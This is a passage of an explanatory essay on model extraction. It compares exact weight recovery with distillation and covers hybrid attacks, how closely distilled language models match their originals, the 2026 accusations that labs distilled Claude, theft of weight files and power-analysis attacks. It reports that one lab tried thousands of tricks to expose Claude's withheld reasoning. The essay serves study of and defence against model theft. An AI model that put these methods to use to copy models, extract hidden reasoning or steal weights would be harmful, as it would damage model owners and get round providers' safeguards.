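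The smaller attack used about 130,000 queries, while the same researchers' differential attack needed about 151,000 for a digit classifier with 12,500 parameters. At the 2020 attack's rate of about 30 queries per weight, copying a network with 193 million parameters would take nearly six billion queries, if the attack worked on that kind of network at all.

### 250 queries

An attacker with many unlabeled images may need far fewer queries. Jagielski and colleagues used MixMatch, a training method in which the copy also learns from its own guesses about images that the oracle never labeled. They tried it on SVHN, a set of digits cropped from photos of house numbers, and on CIFAR-10.

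| Data and method | Accuracy, 250 queries | Accuracy, 4,000 queries | Oracle's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ordinary training | 79.25% | 94.25% | 97.36% |
| SVHN, MixMatch | 95.82% | 97.07% | 97.36% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 53.35% | 86.51% | 95.75% |
| CIFAR-10, MixMatch | 87.98% | 93.29% | 95.75% |

The attacker needed only 250 queries largely because it already had all 73,257 of the oracle's SVHN training images, without their labels. A real thief would have to find a similar collection, which makes the result less alarming. The oracle also contributed little that the attacker could not have got elsewhere, since a person could label 250 house numbers by hand in an hour or so.

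The best SVHN copy agreed with the oracle on 97.61% of the test images, but it repeated at most about 60% of the oracle's mistakes, whereas a perfect copy would repeat all of them. The oracle was wrong on 2.64% of the images and the copy on 2.93%, a total of 5.57 percentage points. They disagreed on 2.39% of the images, and at least one of them was wrong each time, which leaves at most 3.18 points for images both got wrong. The total counts those images twice, so they make up at most 1.59% of the test set.

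### Training twice gives two different models

Jagielski and colleagues tested how close a learning-based copy could get if the attacker knew everything about the original's training. They trained models on the same data from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, and controlled the randomness in the starting weights and in the order of the training examples. They ran each setting ten times.

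| Inputs | Agreement, both fixed | Agreement, neither fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Test pictures | 93.7% | 93.4% |
| Adversarial examples | 73.6% | 67.1% |
| Random pixels | 65.7% | 60.2% |

With only one source fixed, agreement on random pixels was 59.0% or 60.2%, depending on which one. Fixing both barely raised agreement on the test pictures, where the models were about 90% accurate.

With both fixed, the remaining randomness came from the graphics processors used for training. They add long lists of numbers in an order that can vary from run to run, and rounding makes the sum depend on that order. In 16-bit arithmetic, for example, adding 0.003 to 8 twice gives 8, because each addition rounds back down. Adding the small numbers first gives 0.006, and 8 + 0.006 rounds up to 8.0078125. Each training step starts from the weights the previous one produced, so a difference like this can grow.

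It can grow because the training data leaves much of the function undetermined. Suppose the oracle computes ReLU(x), and the attacker has its answers for x = 1, 2 and 3. The copy

ReLU(x) + v ReLU(−x)

matches all three answers for any value of v. The second neuron is inactive on all three inputs, so gradient descent never changes v, and the copy keeps whatever value it started with. If v is −1, the copy outputs −2 at x = −2, where the oracle outputs 0. An attacker using differential querying would have searched the whole line and found the crease at zero. Pictures of clothes are a tiny share of all possible grids of pixels, so a copy trained on them has a great deal of this freedom, which is probably why agreement was so much lower on random pixels.

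Jagielski and Papernot conclude that even an attacker who knew everything about the owner's set-up could not get a high-fidelity copy by learning. That is a fair reading of the experiment, but it used one fixed set of inputs. An attacker who also queried random pixels and trained on the answers would presumably do better on random pixels. Gradient descent can also reach high precision. Zheng and colleagues finish their attack on a transformer block by adjusting all the weights together, and their 64-bit copies match the block to about fifteen digits. However, the earlier steps of their attack have already brought the weights close to the right values. When training starts from random weights, nothing leads it toward the oracle's function on inputs where the attacker has no data.

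Later studies of distillation also found that students don't always choose the same label as their teachers. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), agreement was below 100% across several datasets and amounts of training data. Students that agreed more with their teachers tended to gain more accuracy from distillation.

A thief who distills a model also copies some of its mistakes. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) studied classifiers that sort the sprays of particles from collider experiments. In all 30 teacher-student pairs, the distilled student repeated more of the teacher's mistakes than the same model trained without a teacher. When two teachers disagreed about a background spray, which the classifier should reject, a student was more likely to accept it if its own teacher did.

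### Networks that gradient descent can't learn

Jagielski and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to doubt that learning can achieve high fidelity. It comes from *On the Learnability of Deep Random Networks* (Das, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2019), which studies networks with random weights in which every neuron outputs +1 or −1, depending on the sign of its sum. The paper considers learners that use only statistical queries. Such a learner asks for averages over many inputs, such as how often the output matches the input's third coordinate, and gets each average to within some tolerance, but never uses an individual answer. Gradient descent is usually treated as such a learner because each step follows an average over many examples.

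The proof follows two inputs through the layers. Let c be the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. After one random layer, the expected cosine is

(2/π) arcsin c

Two inputs with a similarity of 0.5 have a similarity of about 0.33 after one layer, 0.22 after two, and 0.006 after ten. Deep in the network, all inputs look unrelated, so the learner can infer almost nothing from the answer to one input about the answer to a similar one. Almost every average the learner can ask for is then close to zero, whatever the weights are. Das and colleagues proved that the number of queries needed to do clearly better than guessing grows exponentially with depth.

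In another experiment, each student trained on ten million answers from a random teacher with 2 to 20 layers. The students were nearly perfect on shallow teachers and no better than guessing on deep ones. Making the students wider or deeper than their teachers did not noticeably help.

The theorem covers less than the experiments. For ReLU, Das and colleagues could only show that the expected cosine shrinks, and left the full result as a conjecture. *A Deep Conditioning Treatment of Neural Networks* (2020) extended the bound to any activation function that meets a certain condition.

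A bigger limitation is that commercial models don't have random weights. They were trained by gradient descent and give useful answers on natural inputs, so at least that part of the function must be learnable. The theorem also doesn't explain why trained copies reach high accuracy but imperfect fidelity. For a random network, its output is the only right answer, so accuracy and fidelity are the same, and the learner fails at both.

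The theorem doesn't apply to differential querying, because the method compares individual answers. Jagielski and colleagues point out that their own attack avoids the bound for this reason. Even so, no differential attack has recovered a complete 20-layer network of ordinary width.

### Computing some weights and learning the rest

An attacker can also combine the two methods. In an early example, Jagielski and colleagues added a repair step to their differential attack, which kept the computed first-layer weights and trained the remaining values. They also tried the reverse, borrowing from differential querying to train a copy to match the oracle's gradients as well as its answers. In a preliminary test on Fashion-MNIST, this raised agreement from 95% to 96.5%, but the attacker needed direct access to the gradients.

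For language models, the final matrix is the natural part to compute, since attackers have extracted it from commercial services. In *Clone What You Can't Steal*, Gharami, Aluvihare and colleagues (2025) reconstruct this matrix from the top logits returned by fewer than 10,000 queries, then distill the rest of the model into a smaller student. The final matrix is a small fraction of a large model, so nearly all of the copy is still learned.

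In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) combine weight recovery with training. They first recover as many hidden neurons' weights as they can, up to scale and sign, using a version of the 2025 label-only attack. They then estimate the biases from known critical points, search for signs that reproduce the oracle's labels, fit an output layer, and train the missing neurons while keeping the recovered ones almost fixed. Their largest targets were two CIFAR-10 classifiers with 832 hidden neurons, one using ReLU and the other using Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by 0.01 instead of replacing them with zero.

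| Classifier | Neurons recovered | Agreement, hybrid | Agreement, distillation alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 499 | 56.4% | 50.3% |
| Leaky ReLU | 807 | 58.3% | 52.9% |

The hybrid's lead was larger on two kinds of random input, at about 34% against 22%. It had no consistent advantage on smaller networks trained on artificial data, where both methods usually agreed with the oracle on every ordinary test input. On these networks, distillation alone did better on random inputs in two of seven comparisons.

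The CIFAR-10 result is weak evidence for hybrids as an attack, because the recovery stage read the oracle's gradients, hidden values and true weights. Biswas and colleagues say so and call the procedure "assisted". In one test on a network with 256 hidden neurons, removing one of these aids cut the number of neurons recovered from 142 to 24. The comparison also matched only the labels used for training. On the artificial-data networks, the recovery stage requested between 0.7 million and 12 million further labels, which a distiller could have used as training data.

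Another of their tests shows that high agreement can reveal little about the weights. They replaced the step that found the signs from the true weights with one that didn't use those weights. The new step got 46% of the signs right, slightly worse than chance. After training, the copies still agreed with the artificial-data oracles on 99.7% of inputs on average, because the trained parts had compensated for the wrong signs.

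### How closely distilled language models match

To distill a language model, an attacker collects prompts, records the oracle's written responses, and trains a smaller model to predict each response token by token. The smaller model is usually an existing open one that can already hold a conversation, so the attacker only has to change its behavior.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, compared six ways of doing this, with Llama 3.3 70B as the oracle and Llama 3.1 8B as the copy. Each attack had 1,000 queries and saw only text. The researchers measured accuracy on six standard tests and, separately, how closely the copy's responses to open-ended prompts resembled the oracle's. On their similarity scale, identical texts score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. Three of the attacks show the contrast:

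| What the copy trains on | Average accuracy | Similarity to the oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Full responses | 61.1% | 0.34 |
| Only the answers, cut out of the responses | 61.1% | 0.07 |
| Full responses, including replies to follow-up questions | 59.1% | 0.35 |

The first two copies do equally well on the tests, but the second writes nothing like the oracle, which might not matter to a thief. More queries didn't reliably help. With 10,000 queries, the first copy became much less similar to the oracle, while its accuracy stayed about the same.

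Hasan (2026) used a stricter test in *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*. Much as cryptographers do when testing ciphers, Hasan checked whether anyone could tell the copy's responses from the oracle's. If the copy were functionally equivalent and run in the same way, nobody could do better than guessing. Hasan trained small Qwen and Llama models on 4,000 responses from larger models in the same families, then tested them on 1,000 new prompts from the same templates.

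| | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of meaning | 0.788 | 0.862 | 0.814 | 0.874 |
| One detector's accuracy | 77.8% | 59.8% | 64.9% | 54.5% |

A second detector fell to 49.9% on the Llama copy, no better than chance. The first could still find differences, and a language model shown pairs of Qwen responses picked out the teacher's 58.1% of the time, counting only pairs where its choice didn't depend on their order. The differences were clearest in style and formatting, in technical questions, and in prompts with typos or odd wording. The similarity scores were already near 0.8 before any distillation, so a score of 0.86 is further from a perfect copy than it sounds.

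Some measures of how closely a student matches its teacher can be misleading. *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026) scored students by how predictable their text was to the teacher. Because repetitive text is very predictable, the most degenerate students scored best on some of these measures in two of three teacher-student pairs. Measuring how well the student predicts the teacher's text avoids this problem.

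All of these tests used prompts similar to the training data. Measurements further afield are scarcer, and they mostly record accuracy instead of agreement. *Do As I Do, Not As I Say* (2026) distilled models that read images, using 300 questions from ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, and then tested them on two other sets of chart questions:

| Test | Student before | Student after | Teacher |
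|---|---|---|---|
| CharXiv | 25.8% | 28.5% | 41.2% |
| ChartQAPro | 27.6% | 31.7% | 40.6% |

Training closed less than a third of the gap to the teacher on both, even though the questions were still about charts. On ChartQA itself, a student of a larger teacher came much closer, scoring 81.2% against the teacher's 85.8%. The teacher also scored every token the student wrote, which gave the student more information than a typical customer gets.

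Accuracy can miss other differences altogether. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which distillation changed a model's social biases, but standard performance scores did not show the change. An attacker who studied the original's biases or refusals through a distilled copy could therefore draw the wrong conclusions, even if the copy did well on every ordinary test.

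## Why would someone stealing a model choose another method?

The argument that exact copying is a poor way to steal a model has two premises. The first is that a thief who wants a working product can usually ignore differences in biases or refusals between the copy and the original, though these matter to someone who wants to learn about the original model. The second is that an exact copy takes more queries the more weights the model has, while the number of queries needed for a distilled copy depends mainly on the task.

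### What 130,000 queries can buy

With roughly 2^17 (about 131,000) queries, Jagielski and colleagues could distill a classifier for photographs in 1,000 classes or recover a digit classifier with 12,500 parameters. On photographs, differential querying would do even worse than this comparison suggests. Each photograph they used was 224 pixels square with three color channels, or 150,528 numbers. Measuring the gradient at a single point takes one query per number, plus one for the starting point. On a fully connected network, 2^17 queries would therefore not be enough to measure the slopes on one side of one crease. A convolutional network would take fewer queries, because each first-layer neuron depends on only a small patch of the image.

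The comparison does leave out the distiller's need for 130,000 suitable photographs and enough computing power to train a large network on them. The differential attack used no data and involved no training.

### The 2026 allegations

Companies' reported behavior is better evidence of what a thief would choose. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training their models on answers from its model, Claude. It counted over 16 million exchanges, each a prompt and its answer, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or only about 700 exchanges per account.

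The prompts were in ordinary language and focused on coding, reasoning and using software tools. Some asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer. Others asked it to grade answers against criteria, so the grades could guide another model's training. Nothing in Anthropic's description resembles a search for weights.

A longer list followed in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, which accuses seven Chinese labs. It gives these counts for five of them, and no new count for MiniMax or SenseTime:

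| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | – | – |

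Several of the labs wanted Claude's hidden reasoning, which Anthropic withholds because it is good training material. One lab sent over 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for exposing the reasoning, and then ran a larger campaign using the tricks that worked. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly also forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and passed off its answers as their own, which would not have required copying the model.

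Three US agencies and OpenAI have joined Anthropic in accusing companies of distillation. The NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies in a joint advisory in September 2026 and called distillation the core of those companies' development strategy. OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation at the end of that month, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

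### Responses and doubts

TechInformed reported in February that none of the three companies had responded publicly. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment in June, according to Chen and Zhang's (2026) article in the state-run Global Times, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. Tian Feng, the expert quoted in the article, called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Tian is a former dean at SenseTime's research institute, and Anthropic later added SenseTime to its list.

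China's commerce ministry responded on September 9, calling the claims groundless and describing distillation as a neutral technique that US companies also use, including on Chinese models (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026).

In July, Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to make its Kimi K3 model. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes a Moonshot employee who pointed out that Fable 5 went public on July 1 and K3 came out on July 15, which left about two weeks for training. This is a reasonable objection to the idea that all of K3 came from Fable 5, but it doesn't rule out a late round of training on Fable 5's answers. The window may also have been longer. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, says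 the end of US export controls on Fable 5 at that time restored customers' access, so some people must have had access earlier.

The public evidence is hard to check. Anthropic says it traced accounts to specific labs through internet addresses, request metadata and reports from other companies, but it has a commercial interest in the matter and mostly describes this evidence without publishing it. The agencies' advisory contains at least one inconsistency. Its list of models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025.

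Whether any of this counts as theft is a separate dispute. Claude's weights never left Anthropic's computers, and the experts in Shen's article noted that nobody holds a copyright in a model's output. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, recalls that Anthropic itself had agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over books it allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. Anthropic calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method" and objects to the false accounts and the breach of its terms.

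The legal uncertainty is a reason to choose distillation. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the US government had put no company on its trade blacklist over distillation by October. Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass a law against it in mid-November, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

### Is the number of weights the real obstacle?

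The alleged campaigns fit the argument that thieves prefer distillation, but they don't show that the number of weights deterred anyone from exact copying. The queries for the two methods might cost similar amounts. The earlier estimate for exactly copying a hypothetical trillion-parameter model was 2.6 × 10¹¹ queries, costing about $5 million. If each of Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges cost 10 cents at the official price, the total would be about $15 million. Uren reports that unofficial resellers in China charge 70% to 90% less, which would reduce that to between $1.5 million and $4.5 million.

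The accused companies could not have chosen exact copying at any price, because no commercial text service sells the kind of access that the $5 million estimate assumes. In theory, 60 million answers could determine a trillion weights if each answer were a vector of 16,384 precise numbers. The 151 million exchanges exceed that number, but both the prompts and the answers were text.

Distillation can also use second-hand answers, which is one practical advantage that query counts don't measure. Many of the resellers' customers are students, programmers and hobbyists, and Uren reports that some resellers keep these customers' conversations and sell them as training data. Anthropic says SenseTime bought such transcripts. They would be useless for differential querying, because the attacker has to choose each input based on earlier answers, and other people's conversations don't contain pairs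 of inputs on either side of a particular crease.

A distiller can also keep working when the owner updates the model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. The answers it had already collected were still useful for training. An attacker halfway through recovering the old model's weights would have had to start again, because further training can change all of them.

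A distiller can also copy only the skills worth having. An exact copy of Claude would include its refusals, which Anthropic expects distilled models to lose.

### How much does distillation save?

In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) doubt that even learning-based copying is worth the effort for a thief. They gave an attacker a random share of the original model's training data and used the model to label it. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, the original was 95.5% accurate. A copy trained on a tenth of the data reached 79.2%, and one trained on half reached 92.1%.

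They then trained copies on the same data with its true labels, and these did almost as well. Seeing the model's full probabilities improved accuracy by about four points when data was scarce, but the advantage disappeared as the data grew. The attacker therefore mainly saved the cost of labeling, and Shafran and colleagues argue that hired workers could often do that for less. The attacker still had to collect the right pictures, which was the expensive part. The ImageNet attack fits this account, since the oracle's labels were only slightly better than the public ones.

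Knowing which inputs matter can greatly reduce what an attacker has to learn. Suppose a classifier separates two classes with a straight line through the origin, and real inputs all lie between 20 and 80 on the horizontal axis. An attacker who knows this has to find one number, the line's slope. If the owner adds bends to the line below 20 and above 80, an attacker who doesn't know which region matters has to learn the bends too, and needs as many as nine numbers.

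Events in 2026 support part of this reasoning. Anthropic says DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi fed their own users' conversations into Claude, so the companies already had realistic inputs and needed only Claude's answers.

The other half of the argument, that answers are cheap, doesn't apply to language models. Labeling a photograph takes one word, while labeling a programming task takes a working program and the reasoning behind it. If an expert charged $50 an hour and took 30 minutes per task, a million answers would cost $25 million, compared with $100,000 for Claude's at 10 cents each. An attacker who saves only on labeling can therefore save a great deal. The companies allegedly kept opening new accounts as Anthropic closed the old ones, which also suggests that the savings were large.

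Nobody has published a good estimate of how much distillation saves in total. Anthropic says it takes "a fraction of the time" and cost of independent development, and the US agencies say much the same, but neither gives figures. The agencies add that DeepSeek's well-known $5.6 million training cost excludes the cost of the data it obtained through distillation.

Copying a model still requires computing power, however much it saves. Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to become 12 months or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A copier still has to pay for most of the ordinary work of building a model, though Shafran and colleagues' view that a copier's costs are comparable to the owner's was too strong for language models.

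### Taking the file

A thief who breaks into the owner's computers and copies the model file can avoid both the training and the queries. The file contains the exact weights, which no number of queries can reveal, and usually comes with enough information to reconstruct the architecture. The number of weights then affects only the download time. At 16 bits per weight, a trillion-parameter model takes up two terabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in under five hours.

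Thefts of this size already happen. Anthropic's September report describes criminals who took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, and a breach of another software company in which bulk theft began within hours of first access. Neither case involved a model's weights, which a leading AI company probably guards better than most companies guard their customer records. But a thief may not have to break in if someone with access passes the file on. Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA models only to approved researchers, yet they appeared on a public file-sharing network in March 2023, about a week after their release.

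Intrusion is plainly a crime, one good defense can stop it completely, and the thief still needs enough chips to run the model. But for someone willing to break the law to get a large model's exact weights, it is the only method with a realistic chance of success.

### Measuring a device's power use

Companies also put models in products they sell, such as cameras, drones and cars, where the buyer can take physical measurements. A chip uses slightly more power when more of the bits it handles change or are set to 1. In power analysis, the attacker feeds the device known inputs, records its power use, and checks which candidate weight best explains the recordings.

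Suppose the device multiplies a secret weight by the inputs 1, 2 and 3. If the weight is 1, the products are 1, 2 and 3 (1, 10 and 11 in binary), so only the third contains two 1s. If the weight is 3, the products are 3, 6 and 9 (11, 110 and 1001 in binary), which all contain two 1s. Power use that rises on the third input therefore points to a weight of 1, and steady power use points to 3.

Qaiss and colleagues simulated an attacker who could read these bit counts perfectly. Copying an eight-layer image network well enough to match its accuracy took 5,000 measurements. VGG-11, a standard 11-layer network, took 20,000. For ResNet-18, which has 21 layers by their count, even 200,000 were not enough. The number of measurements needed grew exponentially with depth but barely depended on the number of weights, presumably because a single recording covers every multiplication the device performs.

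Real measurements are noisy, and even a little noise could increase the number needed by a factor of 100. With a realistic amount of noise, recovering the first layer alone took more than ten million measurements. Qaiss and colleagues know of no attack that has recovered every layer of a realistic trained model from such a device. They also found that natural inputs revealed more about the deep layers than random ones, so this attacker needs some of the same data as someone distilling the model.

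Power analysis isn't yet a practical way to steal a deep network, and it doesn't work on a model in a guarded data center. If a manufacturer leaves a model unencrypted on a device, the buyer can simply copy it.

### When an exact copy is worth its cost

Chen, Dong and colleagues argue that attackers have reason to seek functional equivalence "even though the cost is expensive", because an exact copy can help them fool the original model or learn private facts about its training data. Both uses are forms of reconnaissance, so they don't show that a thief would want an exact copy.

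Even for reconnaissance, a rough copy is often enough. Every adversarial example that Jagielski and colleagues built on their exact copies also fooled the originals. If only two-thirds of the examples built on a distilled copy did so, an attacker with three independent attempts would still succeed at least once 96% of the time. An exact copy is much more useful when the first failure ends the attack, as it might if a fraud check freezes the account.

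RAND's *Model Extraction* similarly compares a stolen model to a training range, where attackers can look for weaknesses before they approach the original. An attacker can make millions of attempts on a copy without the owner noticing. But RAND is describing copies made by training a new model on the original's answers, and it rates the difficulty of making one as low to moderate.

Conclusions about every possible input require exactness. A safety inspector, for example, might want to know whether any combination of sensor readings could make a small controller open a valve at the wrong time. The inspector can search the weights of a functionally equivalent copy for such a combination, and the answer will also hold for the original, within the copy's margin of error. A distilled copy can't settle the question, because it may differ from the original on readings that nobody tested.

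Exact copying also has an advantage for a thief, because differential querying needs no data. Shafran and colleagues found that data matters more than anything else to a learning-based attacker. Suppose a company has spent twenty years recording how its turbines fail, and sells a sensor with a small network that predicts failures. A competitor has no such records and may not know what the readings before a failure look like. A copy trained on the wrong readings could miss failures that an exact copy would predict.

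Someone who owns the device also avoids the usual limits on queries, because no provider can charge for them or close the account. If the device answers 1,000 queries a second, the 3 million queries used in 2020 to recover a one-layer network with 100,480 weights would take 50 minutes. The 930 million used for the eight-layer CIFAR-10 network would take about 11 days.

Whether such a theft would work depends on the device. The established attacks need 64-bit arithmetic and outputs with many digits, or a very large number of labels, while small devices often compute in 16 bits or fewer and may only turn on a warning light. Zheng and colleagues recovered a 16-bit transformer block, which suggests that low precision won't always be a barrier, but they saw the block's full output vector. The competitor could also query the sensor freely and train a copy on its outputs. If the model takes only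 a few inputs, the queries might cover the possible readings well enough, and this approach would be much easier to try first.
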